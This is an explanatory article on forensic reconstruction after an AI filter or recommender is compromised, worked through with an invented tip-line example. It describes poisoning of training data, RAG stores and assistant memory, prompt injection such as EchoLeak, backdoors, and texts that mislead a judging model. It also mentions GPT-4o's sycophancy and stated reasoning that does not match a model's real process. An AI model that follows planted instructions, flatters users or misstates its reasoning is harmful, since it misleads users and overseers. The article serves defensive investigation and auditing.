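# Reconstructing what an AI filter hid or amplified after it is found to be compromised

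## What it means for an AI filter to hide or amplify something

An AI filter, or curator, is an automated system that selects or ranks the items people see. Social media feeds and search rankings are curators, as are tools that shortlist job applicants or sort security alerts. Some use large neural networks, while others use a short formula.

A compromise is any hidden change or defect that makes a curator select differently from how its operators intended. It can be a deliberate attack, an employee's unauthorised edit, an ordinary software fault, or a bias that a model learned from its data. Few documented cases involve an attack, and most of the evidence about what to do afterwards comes from faults and biases. These leave the same problem as an attack, because the curator has run for weeks or years in its altered state and fixing it does nothing for the items that nobody read in the meantime.

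### From candidates to exposure

Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026, gives the usual sequence. The system gathers every new post shared by a user's friends, Pages and groups, except those flagged for breaking the site's rules. A lightweight model cuts this pool to about 500 posts. Other processes reduce the distribution of posts that Meta considers problematic but does not remove, which is known as demotion or downranking. Heavier models then predict how the user would respond to each post (Meta says it uses over 100 prediction models). The system combines the predictions into a relevance score and sorts the posts by it.

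X, the platform that used to be Twitter, published the code for its "For You" feed with a plainer account of the scoring step:

score = Σ (weight of an action × predicted probability of that action)

The actions include liking, replying and sharing, which carry positive weights, and blocking, muting and reporting, which carry negative ones. The system takes the top *K* posts by score, then filters out spam, gore and deleted material. X's model scores each post independently of the others in the batch, although a later step lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author. Tampering with one post's score therefore leaves most other scores unchanged, but it can still push another post out of the top *K* or let one in.

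A feed ranks items, whereas a triage tool usually has a cut-off and sends only the items above it to a person. A low ranking can also hide an item, since a user who stops scrolling at position 30 never sees a post at position 400.

Exposure, the last stage of the pipeline, is an item being shown to a person at some position and time. Investigators who define it differently could report different totals for the same feed in the same week. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* counts a view when a post covers at least half the screen for a quarter of a second. Someone who sees the same post every morning for a week adds seven views but only one viewer. Twitter's researchers instead required half of the post to be visible for half a second.

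### An invented tip line

The running example here is a made-up agency that runs a tip line for reports of corporate wrongdoing. A filter ranks 10,000 reports a month and forwards the top 500 to investigators. For eight months, it marks down reports that name one particular company. In that time, it forwards 4,000 of the 80,000 reports received. Of the 1,600 reports that name the company, it forwards 8.

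### Where a compromise gets in

People can make a recommender amplify something by altering its training data, without changing its code. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) models a music service on which a fraction of users alter the playlists they control so that a recommender trained on those playlists will suggest a chosen song to everyone else.

Many curators built on language models fetch documents before they answer, and some keep notes about a user between sessions. Someone can also steer their later selections by planting text in those documents or notes. Microsoft (2026) found 50 prompts, from 31 companies, written to save a recommendation in an assistant's memory.

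An operator's standing instructions to a model can also hide or amplify material. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed a new instruction to ignore sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. The xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and the company reverted it once people pointed it out, as Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. The edit came to light quickly because xAI, unlike most operators, publishes its chatbot's instructions. Three months later, another edit led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had got round its code review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

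The scoring rules are also vulnerable, since altering one weight or omitting one penalty affects every item it applies to. The outside information a curator relies on is vulnerable too. For example, Meta lists fact-checkers' ratings among its ranking signals. If those ratings stopped arriving, false posts would presumably keep their ordinary rank, even with every model in the system working correctly.

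### Hidden, amplified and displaced items

Whether a curator hid or amplified something depends on comparing its selection with a baseline, the selection it would have made without the compromise. A hidden item is one that the baseline would have shown or forwarded and the compromised curator did not. An amplified item is one that got more exposure than the baseline would have given it. A post can therefore be amplified without being boosted, for example when a rule should have pushed it down and failed to.

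Let *B* be the set of items the baseline would have selected and *A* the set the curator did select. The count of hidden items is

H = (items in *B*) − (items in both *A* and *B*)

and for any group of items the amplification ratio is

R = actual exposure ÷ baseline exposure

A ratio of 1 means no change, and anything below 1 means suppression.

For the tip line, we can start by assuming that reports about the company deserved forwarding as often as other reports, though the figures don't yet support this. The overall rate is 4,000 out of 80,000, or 5%, so the baseline would have forwarded 80 of the 1,600 reports about the company. The compromised filter forwarded 8, which gives a ratio of 8 ÷ 80 = 0.1. If those 8 would also have been among the 80, the filter hid 72. This holds if the filter applied the same penalty to every report naming the company, because such a penalty cannot improve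 a report's rank. If the penalty was erratic, the baseline might not have forwarded some of the 8, and the number hidden could be as high as 80.

The filter still forwarded 500 reports every month, so 72 reports about other companies went to investigators in place of the missing ones. These are displaced items, meaning items that gained or lost a place only because another item moved and space or staff time was limited. By the definitions above they also count as amplified, but their scores never changed, so a search for tampering with them would find nothing. They are also very hard to see in aggregate, because the number of forwarded reports about everyone else rose only from a baseline of 3,920 to 3,992, a ratio of about 1.02. *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022) makes the general point that attention is zero-sum, so selecting any kind of content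 takes attention from all the other kinds. Displacement can also hide items. An attacker who forces 50 items to the top of a full queue hides 50 others, even without knowing what they are.

The ratio comes from research on Twitter. When the company introduced algorithmic ranking in 2016, it left a random 1% of users on a reverse-chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared the two groups. On the paper's scale, 0% means equal reach, so 50% is a ratio of 1.5, and the tip line's ratio of 0.1 would be −90%. Canada's Conservatives had an amplification of 167% and the Liberals 43% when each party was measured as a group, but there was no significant link between party and amplification when politicians were measured individually. Both results hold because politicians in one party can reach overlapping audiences, so the party's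 combined reach is not the sum of its members'. An investigator therefore has to choose the unit (report, author, company) before calculating anything, or risk choosing it afterwards to suit the answer.

A ratio is also unreliable when the baseline is close to zero. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 AI-driven accounts on X and used a ratio for overall results. For daily figures they used the difference between the two feeds' rates, because on many days an account's chronological feed held no toxic posts and a ratio would have meant dividing by zero. The difference also shows how much exposure was added. A rise from one view to ten is tenfold, but it is only nine more views.

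### Compared with what?

All of this depends on *B*, which never happened. Stray and colleagues consider possible baselines for a social feed, including a chronological list, a textbook algorithm and an earlier version of the platform's own algorithm, and conclude that none is natural or impartial. Chronological order favours whoever posts most often and has no defence against spam. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) adds that a chronological feed would make little sense for YouTube, Netflix or Amazon.

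An investigator of a compromised filter has a narrower problem than an auditor of algorithms in general. The investigator has to work out what the filter would have done had it worked as intended, not whether a feed should rank posts at all. But "as intended" has at least four readings, and they give different counts of what was hidden or amplified.

The most obvious baseline is the last clean version of the curator, as it stood the day before the change. It isolates the compromise well, provided someone knows the date and the old version still runs. But it becomes outdated. A filter from January predates the kind of fraud that appeared in May, and would have missed some of those reports even without being compromised. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) uses a related baseline, the rate at which test accounts saw content matching their interests before any marked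 rise began. It also uses a second baseline, an average over other accounts, and reports the band between the two instead of a single line, which seems like good practice.

The repaired version is up to date, but engineers rarely fix one thing at a time. If the repair also brought a better model, the comparison counts mistakes the old model would have made anyway as effects of the compromise. Morosini and colleagues face a similar problem on X, where the two feeds differ in both their ranking and their pool of posts, so their ratio measures the whole effect of switching feeds.

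Written policy has the advantage that people agreed to it in advance, but it is vague about quantity. A rule to reduce the distribution of spam does not specify by how much, and a rule to forward every credible allegation of bribery does not account for a limit of 500 a month.

The remaining baseline is human judgement, where investigators read the old reports and mark the ones they would have wanted. This is the closest to the filter's purpose, but it holds the compromised filter to a standard that the clean one may never have met. Suppose investigators would have picked 120 of the company's 1,600 reports where the clean filter would have picked 80. At least 112 wanted reports then went missing, but 40 of the shortfall comes from the filter's ordinary limits rather than the compromise. Someone apportioning blame therefore needs to compare against the clean filter, while someone deciding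 which reports to reopen probably wants the investigators' picks.

For feeds, the baseline also depends on an assumption about what users would have done. In the simulations in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023), users who blindly followed recommendations ended up at niche content, while those who chose by their own preferences consumed less extreme material than they would have with no recommender.

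### Facebook's ranking failure, October 2021 to March 2022

A software fault at Facebook shows how much trouble these definitions cause in practice. The main account, The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), drew on a leaked internal report. In October 2021 engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. The ranking system was distributing posts it should have suppressed, from accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly found to be spreading misinformation, and views of those posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The engineers could not find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks, then returned several times until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. During the same period the system also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The internal documents dated the fault to 2019, two years before anyone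 noticed an effect, and The Verge saw no sign of malice.

The leaked report also said up to half of all News Feed views were exposed to potential "integrity risks", but Meta disputed the impression this gave. Its spokesperson Joe Osborne said inconsistencies "on five separate occasions" coincided with small, temporary increases in internal metrics, and that the bug had no meaningful long-term effect on them. Meta told Protocol, for *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022), that The Verge had "vastly overstated" the problem, because most posts are never eligible for demotion and the bug affected only a very small number of views. Silicon Republic received the same statement.

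These claims can all be true. The 30% is an amplification ratio of up to 1.3 for one class of account, as The Verge clarified after publication. "Half of all views" most likely describes how much of the feed passed through the faulty step, which measures how much could have been affected, not how much harm was done. Meta's "very small number" is a share of everything on Facebook. If the affected accounts normally drew one view in a thousand (an invented figure), a 30% rise would add three views in every ten thousand. On a feed with billions of users, that could still be a very large number of views.

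Nobody outside Meta has the baseline exposure figures needed to turn a ratio into a count. Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*, complained that Osborne offered no data for the claim of no meaningful impact, and that readers still did not know how many posts or extra views were involved. Readers could not easily check for themselves, either. Protocol pointed out that Meta had closed CrowdTangle, the main tool for tracking popular posts, to new users, and that even a visible rise in violent content might have come from Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Content Distribution Guidelines that Facebook published in September 2021 would not have filled the gap. Smith (2022), in *'Massive ranking failure' meant Facebook showed users nudity, violence, and Russian misinformation*, lists some of the categories they demote, such as spam and false information. But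 the company had not disclosed how much a demotion reduces a post's reach, so outsiders could tell the direction of the failure's effect but could not work out its size.

### What an investigator has to find out

Someone investigating the tip-line case has better access than Facebook's critics had, but still starts with little more than 8 forwarded reports and a suspicion. They first need to learn what changed and when. The example gives the eight-month period, but a real investigator would have to establish it. Facebook's fault had no visible effect for two years, so the investigator should not assume that the problem began with the first complaint. Then they must work out which of the 1,592 reports left behind should have been forwarded, and which reports took their places.

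The next question is what followed from those selections. An investigator may have closed a file on the company for lack of a second witness while the second witness's report sat below the cut-off. If the filter learns from investigators' decisions, the lack of action on the company may also have influenced its later selections. The last question is what anyone can still repair. In month nine, a report of a fraud that is still going on is worth reading, but a report that gave the date of a meeting in month two may not be.

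## Finding the cause and dating the compromise

The tip-line investigator needs to know when the filter started marking down reports about the company, when it stopped, and whether it treated any other reports the same way. If the investigator sets the start date one month too late, the inquiry will leave out 10,000 reports.

A fault and its effects can start at different times. At Facebook, the ranking fault came two years before the surge. The effects can also continue after a repair. Repairing the filter on Monday does not correct the score it gave on Friday to a report still waiting in the queue, and an operator with many servers may take days to replace the faulty version on all of them.

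### Change histories

Most operators keep some history of changes to a curator's code, model, scoring weights and standing instructions. The investigator can list every change from the months before the first known oddity and pick out those that could have caused it. This works well for a small system, but a large engineering team may make dozens of changes a day, and a description such as "minor ranking update" is too vague to rule a change out.

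The history also includes only the changes that people recorded. The edit that led Grok to bring up "white genocide" bypassed xAI's code review, and an intruder is unlikely to record a change. Investigators should therefore compare the running files with the approved versions, usually by comparing their hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. If every file matches and the history shows no changes in the relevant weeks, the cause probably lies outside the system, perhaps in a planted document or an outside data feed that stopped.

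### Testing saved versions

If the operator kept old versions of the curator, the investigator can run them on one fixed set of items and see where the behaviour changes. For the tip line, a good set would contain pairs of reports that are identical except for the company's name. A clean version gives both reports about the same score, while a compromised one scores the report about the company well below the other.

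The investigator can find the first compromised version by testing only a few. Suppose the agency has 32 weekly versions, and the investigator knows that the version before week 1 was clean and that week 32 is compromised. The first compromised version could be any of the 32. The investigator tests week 16 and finds it clean, so the change came in weeks 17 to 32. Week 24 is compromised, which leaves weeks 17 to 24. Week 20 is clean, week 22 is compromised and week 21 is clean, so the compromise arrived in week 22. Each test halves the number of candidates, so *n* versions need log₂ *n* tests (rounded up), and 32 versions need five. An archive of 64 weeks, more than the tip line's eight months, needs only six. Programmers call this bisection and routinely use it to find the change that broke a program.

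One wrong result sends the rest of the search into the wrong half. If each test has a 5% chance of error, all five come out right only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The investigator can check for such an error by running the versions from weeks 21 and 22 again on a much larger set of items. If an earlier test was wrong, the two will behave alike.

The search also assumes that the fault persisted once introduced, which can be wrong. Facebook's surge, for example, subsided and came back several times. Suppose the tip-line filter was compromised in weeks 6 to 9, clean until week 21, and compromised again from week 22. The investigator would find week 16 clean, test only later versions, and miss the earlier episode. Testing every fourth version takes eight tests and catches any episode of at least four weeks. Testing a small filter takes so little compute that the investigator might as well test all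 32 versions.

A compromised version can also pass the test, because a backdoor makes a model misbehave only when the input contains a particular trigger, which the test set may lack. Kobie (2026) reported in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft research showed small changes to a model's weights could plant a backdoor, though the company had not seen anyone use the technique. If a curator fetches documents, an old version will fetch today's documents unless the operator restores the old ones as well. If all 32 versions behave identically, the compromise is probably in something they share.

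### Breaks in the exposure data

Records of which items reached people can date a compromise even if nobody kept the filter's old versions. The tip line received about 200 reports a month naming the company. A clean filter would forward 10 of them at the usual 5% rate, but the compromised filter forwarded about one. If each report had an independent 5% chance of being forwarded, a clean filter would forward one or none in about one month out of 2,500. This is strong evidence if the investigator already suspected this company, but weaker if they found it by searching the whole archive, because an agency that checked 50 companies of this size every month for four years would expect about one such month by chance.

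A break test handles the case where the date is unknown. For every candidate date *t*, the investigator calculates

LR(*t*) = 2 × [log-likelihood with separate forwarding rates before and after *t* − log-likelihood with one rate throughout]

The log-likelihood measures how well an assumed rate fits the recorded counts, so LR is large when splitting the history at *t* improves the fit a lot. The date with the highest LR is the best estimate of the break. But the highest LR across many dates is often fairly large even when the rate never changed. The investigator can simulate several thousand histories with a constant rate and record the highest LR in each to see how large it gets by chance.

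How precisely a break test can date the change depends on the number of reports. The agency receives about 46 reports on the company a week, and a clean filter would forward none of them in about 9% of weeks. The test could therefore place the change in a particular month but not reliably in a particular week. Version tests could then identify the week, leaving the investigator only a few days of change history to read.

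A sudden change in exposure may have a cause other than the filter. Senders may have started to write less detailed reports about the company, just as Russia's invasion of Ukraine could have explained a rise in violent posts on Facebook. Comparing the company with similar firms over the same months controls for any cause that affected them all. If the filter learned its bias gradually, the data will show a gradual change, and any single start date will be somewhat arbitrary.

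### Tracing poisoned training data

Suppose the versions from weeks 21 and 22 differ only in their training data. The investigator now knows when the compromise arrived but not which of perhaps a million training examples caused it. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first method for finding those examples. It requires the model, its training procedure, all of the training data, and the exact input and wrong label from one known error.

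Judging examples one at a time works badly, because poisoning depends on many examples acting together. Influence functions, an older technique that estimates each example's effect on an output, scored below 69% on both precision and recall in a simple case. (Precision is the share of flagged examples that really are poison, and recall is the share of the poison that the method flags.) On a larger dataset, the calculation had still not finished after 15 days. Shan and colleagues instead remove innocent examples in groups until only the poison remains:

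1. For each training example, calculate the direction in which the model's final layer would shift if the model had learned nothing from that example.
2. Sort the examples into two clusters according to those directions, so that examples with similar effects end up together.
3. For each cluster, adjust a copy of the model until it has effectively forgotten the cluster, then give the copy the misclassified input.
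4. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong label as the original was, discard the cluster as innocent. Split what remains and repeat until nothing more can go.

The comparison in step 4 is

ℓ(*F*(*x*), *y*) ≥ ℓ(*F*⁻(*x*), *y*)

where *x* is the misclassified input, *y* the wrong label, *F* the original model, *F*⁻ the copy, and ℓ a loss that is low when a model is confident in *y*. In one experiment the loss started at 0.09. It fell to 0.02 after the copy forgot an innocent cluster and jumped to 6.91 after it forgot the poisoned one, so the two were easy to tell apart.

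The researchers tested the method on six kinds of attack against image and malware classifiers, with 1,000 errors for each combination of attack and dataset. Average precision was at least 98.4% and average recall at least 96.8%. The malware test is the closest to a triage tool, since the poison made the classifier label malicious files as harmless. In that test, the method reached 99.2% precision and 98.2% recall. Tracing one error took between two minutes and three and a half hours.

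The researchers then tested the method against simulated attackers who knew how it worked. Making poisoned examples resemble harmless ones cut precision to about 96%, but it also cut the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 28%, and a closer resemblance stopped the attack from working at all. Scattering decoy examples between the poisoned and harmless data lowered precision further, from 99.8% to 94.1% on a face-recognition model, but again the attack mostly failed. The method can't trace an attack made by editing a model's weights directly, because that leaves no poisoned examples to find. It also finds only the poisoned examples behind the reported error, so a second, unrelated attack would remain in place.

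*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to models that many separate participants train together. Its method also starts from a misclassified input, and it identifies the malicious participants.

### Tracing poisoned documents

Many newer curators can go wrong without any change to their training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever picks the few stored texts most similar to a user's question, often five, and a language model answers from them. An attacker who adds texts to the store can control the answer to a chosen question. Operators often rent both the retriever and the model from another company and can't inspect their parameters, so they can't use Poison Forensics.

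*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, a system that looks for the stored texts responsible for a wrong answer. It needs the question, the wrong answer that a user reported, and full access to the stored texts. The system fetches the five texts closest to the question and asks a language model whether each one pushes towards the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true. It sets aside the texts that do, fetches replacements, and repeats the check until it has five that don't.

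The researchers ran three attacks on three public question-answering datasets, planting five poisoned texts per question and collecting 50 wrong answers for each combination of attack and dataset. RAGForensics wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of harmless texts and missed at most 3.2% of poisoned ones. When attackers also inserted the correct answer into the poisoned text, or a sentence claiming that the text would lead to that answer, the worst miss rate rose only to 4.7%. Removing the flagged texts did not always restore correct answers. On one dataset, the attacker's answers disappeared, but the system answered only 52% to 56% of the questions correctly.

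In a second paper from the same group, *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) found a much larger weakness in RAGForensics. They tested it on attacks that make a system refuse to answer, which are about as close as this research comes to hiding something. It missed between 54% and 87% of the poisoned texts on the two datasets reported in the paper's main text. The researchers attribute the misses to instructions inside those texts that misled the language model judging them.

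Their replacement, RAGOrigin, ranks the stored texts by similarity to the question and feeds them to the language model in batches of five. It checks whether each batch reproduces the reported answer, rather than relying on a model's verdict about each text. The search stops once only half of the batches tested so far have reproduced the answer. If all the poison is in the first batch, the second won't reproduce the answer, and the search ends with ten suspects out of several million texts.

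RAGOrigin then gives each suspect a score:

RS = (ES + SC + GC) ÷ 3

ES is how similar the retriever rates the text to the question. The other two scores come from a small language model given the text: SC measures how well it can predict the question, and GC measures how likely it is to produce the wrong answer. The system puts all three scores on a common scale and averages them. It then divides the suspect texts into two clusters by average score and flags the higher one, so nobody has to choose a threshold.

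Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin on nine attacks and five datasets of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, with 100 wrong answers for each combination. It wrongly flagged no more than 3% of the harmless suspects and missed under 1% of the poisoned texts. Each answer took about two seconds and cost a small fraction of a cent. The researchers also padded the poisoned texts with harmless material, poison meant for a different question, or strings they had optimised to lower the scores. On the dataset they report in most detail, the false alarm rate was then at most 4% and the miss rate was zero to two decimal places.

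These figures probably overstate how well both systems would work in practice. The researchers launched every attack themselves, so they knew that each wrong answer came from poison. A real complaint may concern an ordinary mistake by the model, and because RAGOrigin always divides the suspect texts into two groups, it will flag some even when none are poisoned. The researchers suggest first asking the model the same question without any documents. If it makes the same mistake, the documents didn't cause it, and this check recognised 97% of ordinary errors. Deliberately false complaints are harder to deal with. Someone could use the tracing tool to hide information by reporting a correct answer as wrong, so that the operator deletes the genuine documents behind it. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a person check the flagged texts before anyone removes them. Neither system can trace an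 untargeted attack, in which the poison produces random wrong answers instead of one chosen answer.

### Recommendations planted in an assistant's memory

Attempts to plant text in an assistant's saved notes have been found outside the laboratory. In a February 2026 study of what it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning, Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. Many of the prompts were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in, which asked for a summary of the page and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, and the researchers traced the practice to free tools marketed as a way to get noticed by AI.

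An organisation can search for past clicks on such links with queries that Microsoft supplies for its own security software. The queries find links to well-known assistants where the prompt in the link contains words such as "remember", "trusted" or "authoritative". Separate queries cover emails, Teams messages and clicks. They search one week by default and 30 days at most, so an organisation could not use them to repeat the study's 60-day review. The click query works only for customers who have turned on Safe Links, Microsoft's link-checking feature, and all three queries miss prompts that use other words or another language.

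The study counts attempts but doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction, or which later advice changed as a result. Clicking an old link again won't show whether it worked at the time, because the assistants' defences keep changing and several attacks that once worked no longer do. The list of saved memories is better evidence if the user hasn't cleared it, but even a confirmed entry doesn't show which answers it affected. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (2026) describes a security firm's analysis in which an agent picks up a false "fact" from hidden text on a web page and relies on it weeks later in unrelated tasks. An investigator therefore can't limit the search to conversations about the company in question.

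### When nobody reports a wrong output

All the tracing methods for training data and documents start from an error that someone noticed. People see amplified items and may complain about them, but a hidden item usually produces no complaint. The tip line's investigators saw 500 reports a month, and the reports that replaced the missing ones were genuine. The senders of the missing reports heard nothing, but the filter leaves out about 95% of reports even when it is working properly, and those senders hear nothing either.

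To start tracing, an investigator needs at least one item that the curator demonstrably treated wrongly. The most dependable source is a test item whose correct treatment someone decided in advance. The agency could write a strong report and submit copies that differ only in the company named. Every copy deserves roughly the same score, so nobody has to decide exactly where the report should rank. The company in the example accounts for 2% of reports, so if the agency chose companies at random, it would need 149 test reports for a 95% chance that at least one named it. Working through a list of the companies that come up most often would take far fewer.

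Regular test items also help with dating, since the month in which one first fails is the latest the compromise could have begun. However, a test report that reaches the top 500 displaces a real one unless staff withdraw it and forward the next in line. Running the tests on a separate copy of the filter avoids this but misses any tampering that affects only the live system. An attacker who learns to recognise test items can also let them through while still hiding real reports.

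Complaints from senders take less effort to collect but are less complete. An agency that gives each sender a reference number and a way to ask what happened can count the queries about each company and look for unusual clusters. However, anonymous sources may never ask, and persistent people will be over-represented. When a newspaper or court case exposes a fraud, the agency can also check whether anyone had already reported it and where the filter ranked that report.

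If none of these works, someone can read the rejected reports. If the filter hid 72 reports among the 76,000 it did not forward, a reader picking at random would need to read about 3,200 for a 95% chance of finding one. Among the 1,592 unforwarded reports that name the company, 65 would be enough. Even a vague suspicion about who benefited therefore saves a lot of reading, assuming the reader recognises a hidden report on sight.

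## The records that reconstruction needs

The agency can read the rejected reports only if it kept them. If it stored only the reports it forwarded, it would have 4,000 documents from the eight months, 8 of them about the company, and could not find the other 1,592.

### A log entry for a withheld report

Suppose the agency logged everything and the compromise was a false note planted in the filter's memory. The table shows what the log could hold for one hidden report, and what nobody could work out later if a field were missing.

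| Field | Entry | Unanswerable without it |
|---|---|---|
| Report and time | No. 3,817 of month five, received on day 11 at 09:42 | Whether the report arrived during the compromise |
| Candidate pool | List of all 10,000 reports ranked that month | What share of any group the filter forwarded, and which reports took the places of hidden ones |
| Input | The 412 words the filter received, after machine translation | Whether the report deserved forwarding |
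| Versions | Model 5.2, instructions 14, scoring weights 9, with a hash of each | Which changes could explain the score |
| Retrieved material | Two old case summaries and note 88: "complaints about this company are unfounded" | Whether the fault lay in the model or in what it read |
| Score and cut-off | 0.61, rank 1,312; cut-off 0.74 | How narrowly the report missed |
| Randomness | Seed 40771; propensity 0 | Whether chance could have changed the result |
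| Exposure | None | Whether anyone saw the report by another route |
| Human action | None on the report. Reviewer 12 closed the file on the company in month six for lack of a second witness | Which decision the report might have changed |

Reconstruction needs a record of the candidate pool, meaning everything the curator chose from. This record is easy to neglect because most of the items in it are ones nobody wanted. The tip line's 5% baseline rate comes from all 80,000 reports. Without the rejected ones, the agency would know that 8 reports about the company came through, but not whether 10 or 1,600 had arrived. For a feed, the pool must be recorded at each stage. Meta's system makes a first cut before its heavier models score anything, so a log of final scores would omit any post removed in that cut.

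The input field has to hold what the filter received, which may differ from what the sender wrote. If a machine translation turned "bribe" into "gift" before the filter scored the message, the original text would get a different score, and an investigator who had only the original might blame the model. A saved web address is even less useful, because the page may have changed.

The agency needs each version of the model itself, as well as its version number. If an outside supplier ran the model and has since retired it, the logged scores may be the only evidence of how it behaved.

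A propensity is the probability that the curator would show a given item in a given situation. The tip line has a strict cut-off, so the propensity is 0 for a withheld report and 1 for a forwarded one. The seed, the starting number for the filter's random choices, only settles ties there. A feed that mixes in some random posts has propensities between 0 and 1. It needs to save them when it selects posts, because they depend on what else was in the pool. A language model may also score the same report 0.61 on one run and 0.64 on the next. Without the seed, an investigator can't easily tell that variation from the effect of a weak compromise.

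Someone who has the pool, the inputs, the retrieved material and the right versions can recompute a lost score, but can't work out from them whether a reviewer opened a report or why the reviewer closed a file. An agency short of space should therefore discard the scores before the records of exposures and human actions. A staff list can't replace those records. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, recommends recording the named reviewer, what that person had authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, who hears about it next, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

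### Provenance records

The log entry shows that the filter read note 88, but not how the note got there. Finding that out requires a provenance record, which shows where an input, model version, stored memory or output came from and what it was derived from. For note 88, it might show that the filter wrote the note in month one, after fetching a particular web page to check an unrelated report.

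Investigators can follow these records in both directions. They can trace the low score back to the note and then to the web page. They can also start from the note and list every report the filter scored with the note in its input. That list might include reports about a supplier with a similar name, which nobody would have thought to check. The organisations that clicked on the planted "Summarize with AI" links have no such list. The list shows only which scores the note could have changed, because the filter may have scored some of those reports the same way without it.

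Provenance records also trace models to their training data. If the agency trained model 5.2 on investigators' decisions from months one to four, the provenance record marks the model as suspect even after someone deletes the note.

Summaries can be hard to trace to their sources. Suppose the filter condenses ten documents into one paragraph and stores it under the date of the job that produced it. Unless the job also records the ten documents, an investigator who finds a false sentence in the paragraph can trace it to the job but no further. Nobody can reliably add the missing source records afterwards.

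### Proposals written for AI agents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out the records that investigators need when an AI agent causes harm. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools such as a web browser. The paper sorts causes into flaws in the system itself, conditions in its surroundings (such as a web page with hidden commands) and errors in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. It matches each type of record to the causes it can reveal.

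The first report of an incident should give the exact model and system version, any settings that aren't sensitive, a basic description of the tools involved and a redacted activity log. Developers and the companies running the agent should keep far more and hand it over on request, including the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with timestamps and anonymised user identifiers. They should also keep a record of each tool's state before, during and after use, and a change log for each new version that covers training data, feedback, learning methods and the surrounding code.

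To re-create an incident, investigators also need the same model version, runtime environment, random seeds and temperature, a setting that controls how much the model's outputs vary. They may need the surrounding code and access to the model's internals too. Since companies guard these closely, Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators work on company premises or through a purpose-built interface.

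Their case study is EchoLeak, a security hole in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a malicious email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Outside researchers found it and Microsoft fixed it. The public advisories describe what happened but omit the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether Copilot failed to separate the hidden command from the user's request, or identified it and complied anyway.

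Much of this also applies to curators. A feed or triage tool is a chain of components, and logging each one separately shows where an item dropped out. Change logs are useful here too, though they may not reveal a single cause. After an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company concluded that the problem may have come from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial individually.

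The proposals fit filters less well on timing. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing complete logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation needs them. Their example is Anthropic, which in 2025 kept logs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage rules. An agent's unauthorised purchase will probably prompt a complaint within 30 days, but a report withheld by a filter may never prompt one. If the tip-line agency had followed the same default and noticed the problem at the end of month eight, it would have lost the logs from the first seven months.

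An agent's log records what the agent did, but the harm from a curator often comes from the items it passed over. Logs of every component would include the candidate pool if one component was a ranker. However, the paper doesn't specifically recommend logging rejected candidates or what people did with the output, so a curator's operator would have to add both.

The written reasoning that many models produce is on the paper's list, but it needs caution in any system. A filter's reasoning might attribute its score of 0.61 to the report's vagueness, but as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge, such reasoning doesn't always match how the model reached its output. A better test would be to have the filter score two copies of the report that differ only in the company's name.

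### Showing that nobody rewrote the log

An intruder who can alter the filter may be able to alter its log, and an operator facing a lawsuit has a reason to. A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent this, but it lets other people detect it. The simplest design links the entries through their hashes:

hash₁ = hash(entry₁)

hashₙ = hash(hashₙ₋₁ followed by entryₙ)

Each hash depends on the one before it. If someone changes the score of report 3,817 from 0.61 to 0.75, the hash for that entry changes, and so does every later hash.

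This isn't enough by itself, because a person with full control of the log can change the score and recalculate the rest of the chain in seconds. So the agency has to send its latest hash to someone else at regular intervals, such as an auditor or a court. Once the auditor holds the hash from the end of day 11, nobody can change an entry from that day or earlier without producing a mismatch. If the agency sends one hash a day, an intruder still has up to a day to alter new entries unnoticed, which for the tip line means about 330 reports.

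Checking one old entry in a chain means recalculating everything after it. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. The agency hashes every report, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until a single hash, called the root, is left. To prove that a report is in the tree, the agency supplies one neighbouring hash for each level. A proof for one report among *n* therefore needs log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up, which is 14 for 10,000 reports and 20 for a million. A whistleblower could use these hashes to confirm that the log contains their report, without seeing anyone else's. Web browsers already rely on this structure in Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs that helps expose wrongly issued website certificates.

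An operator could still keep two trees and show one to auditors and the other to senders. Several outsiders should therefore hold copies of the root and compare them.

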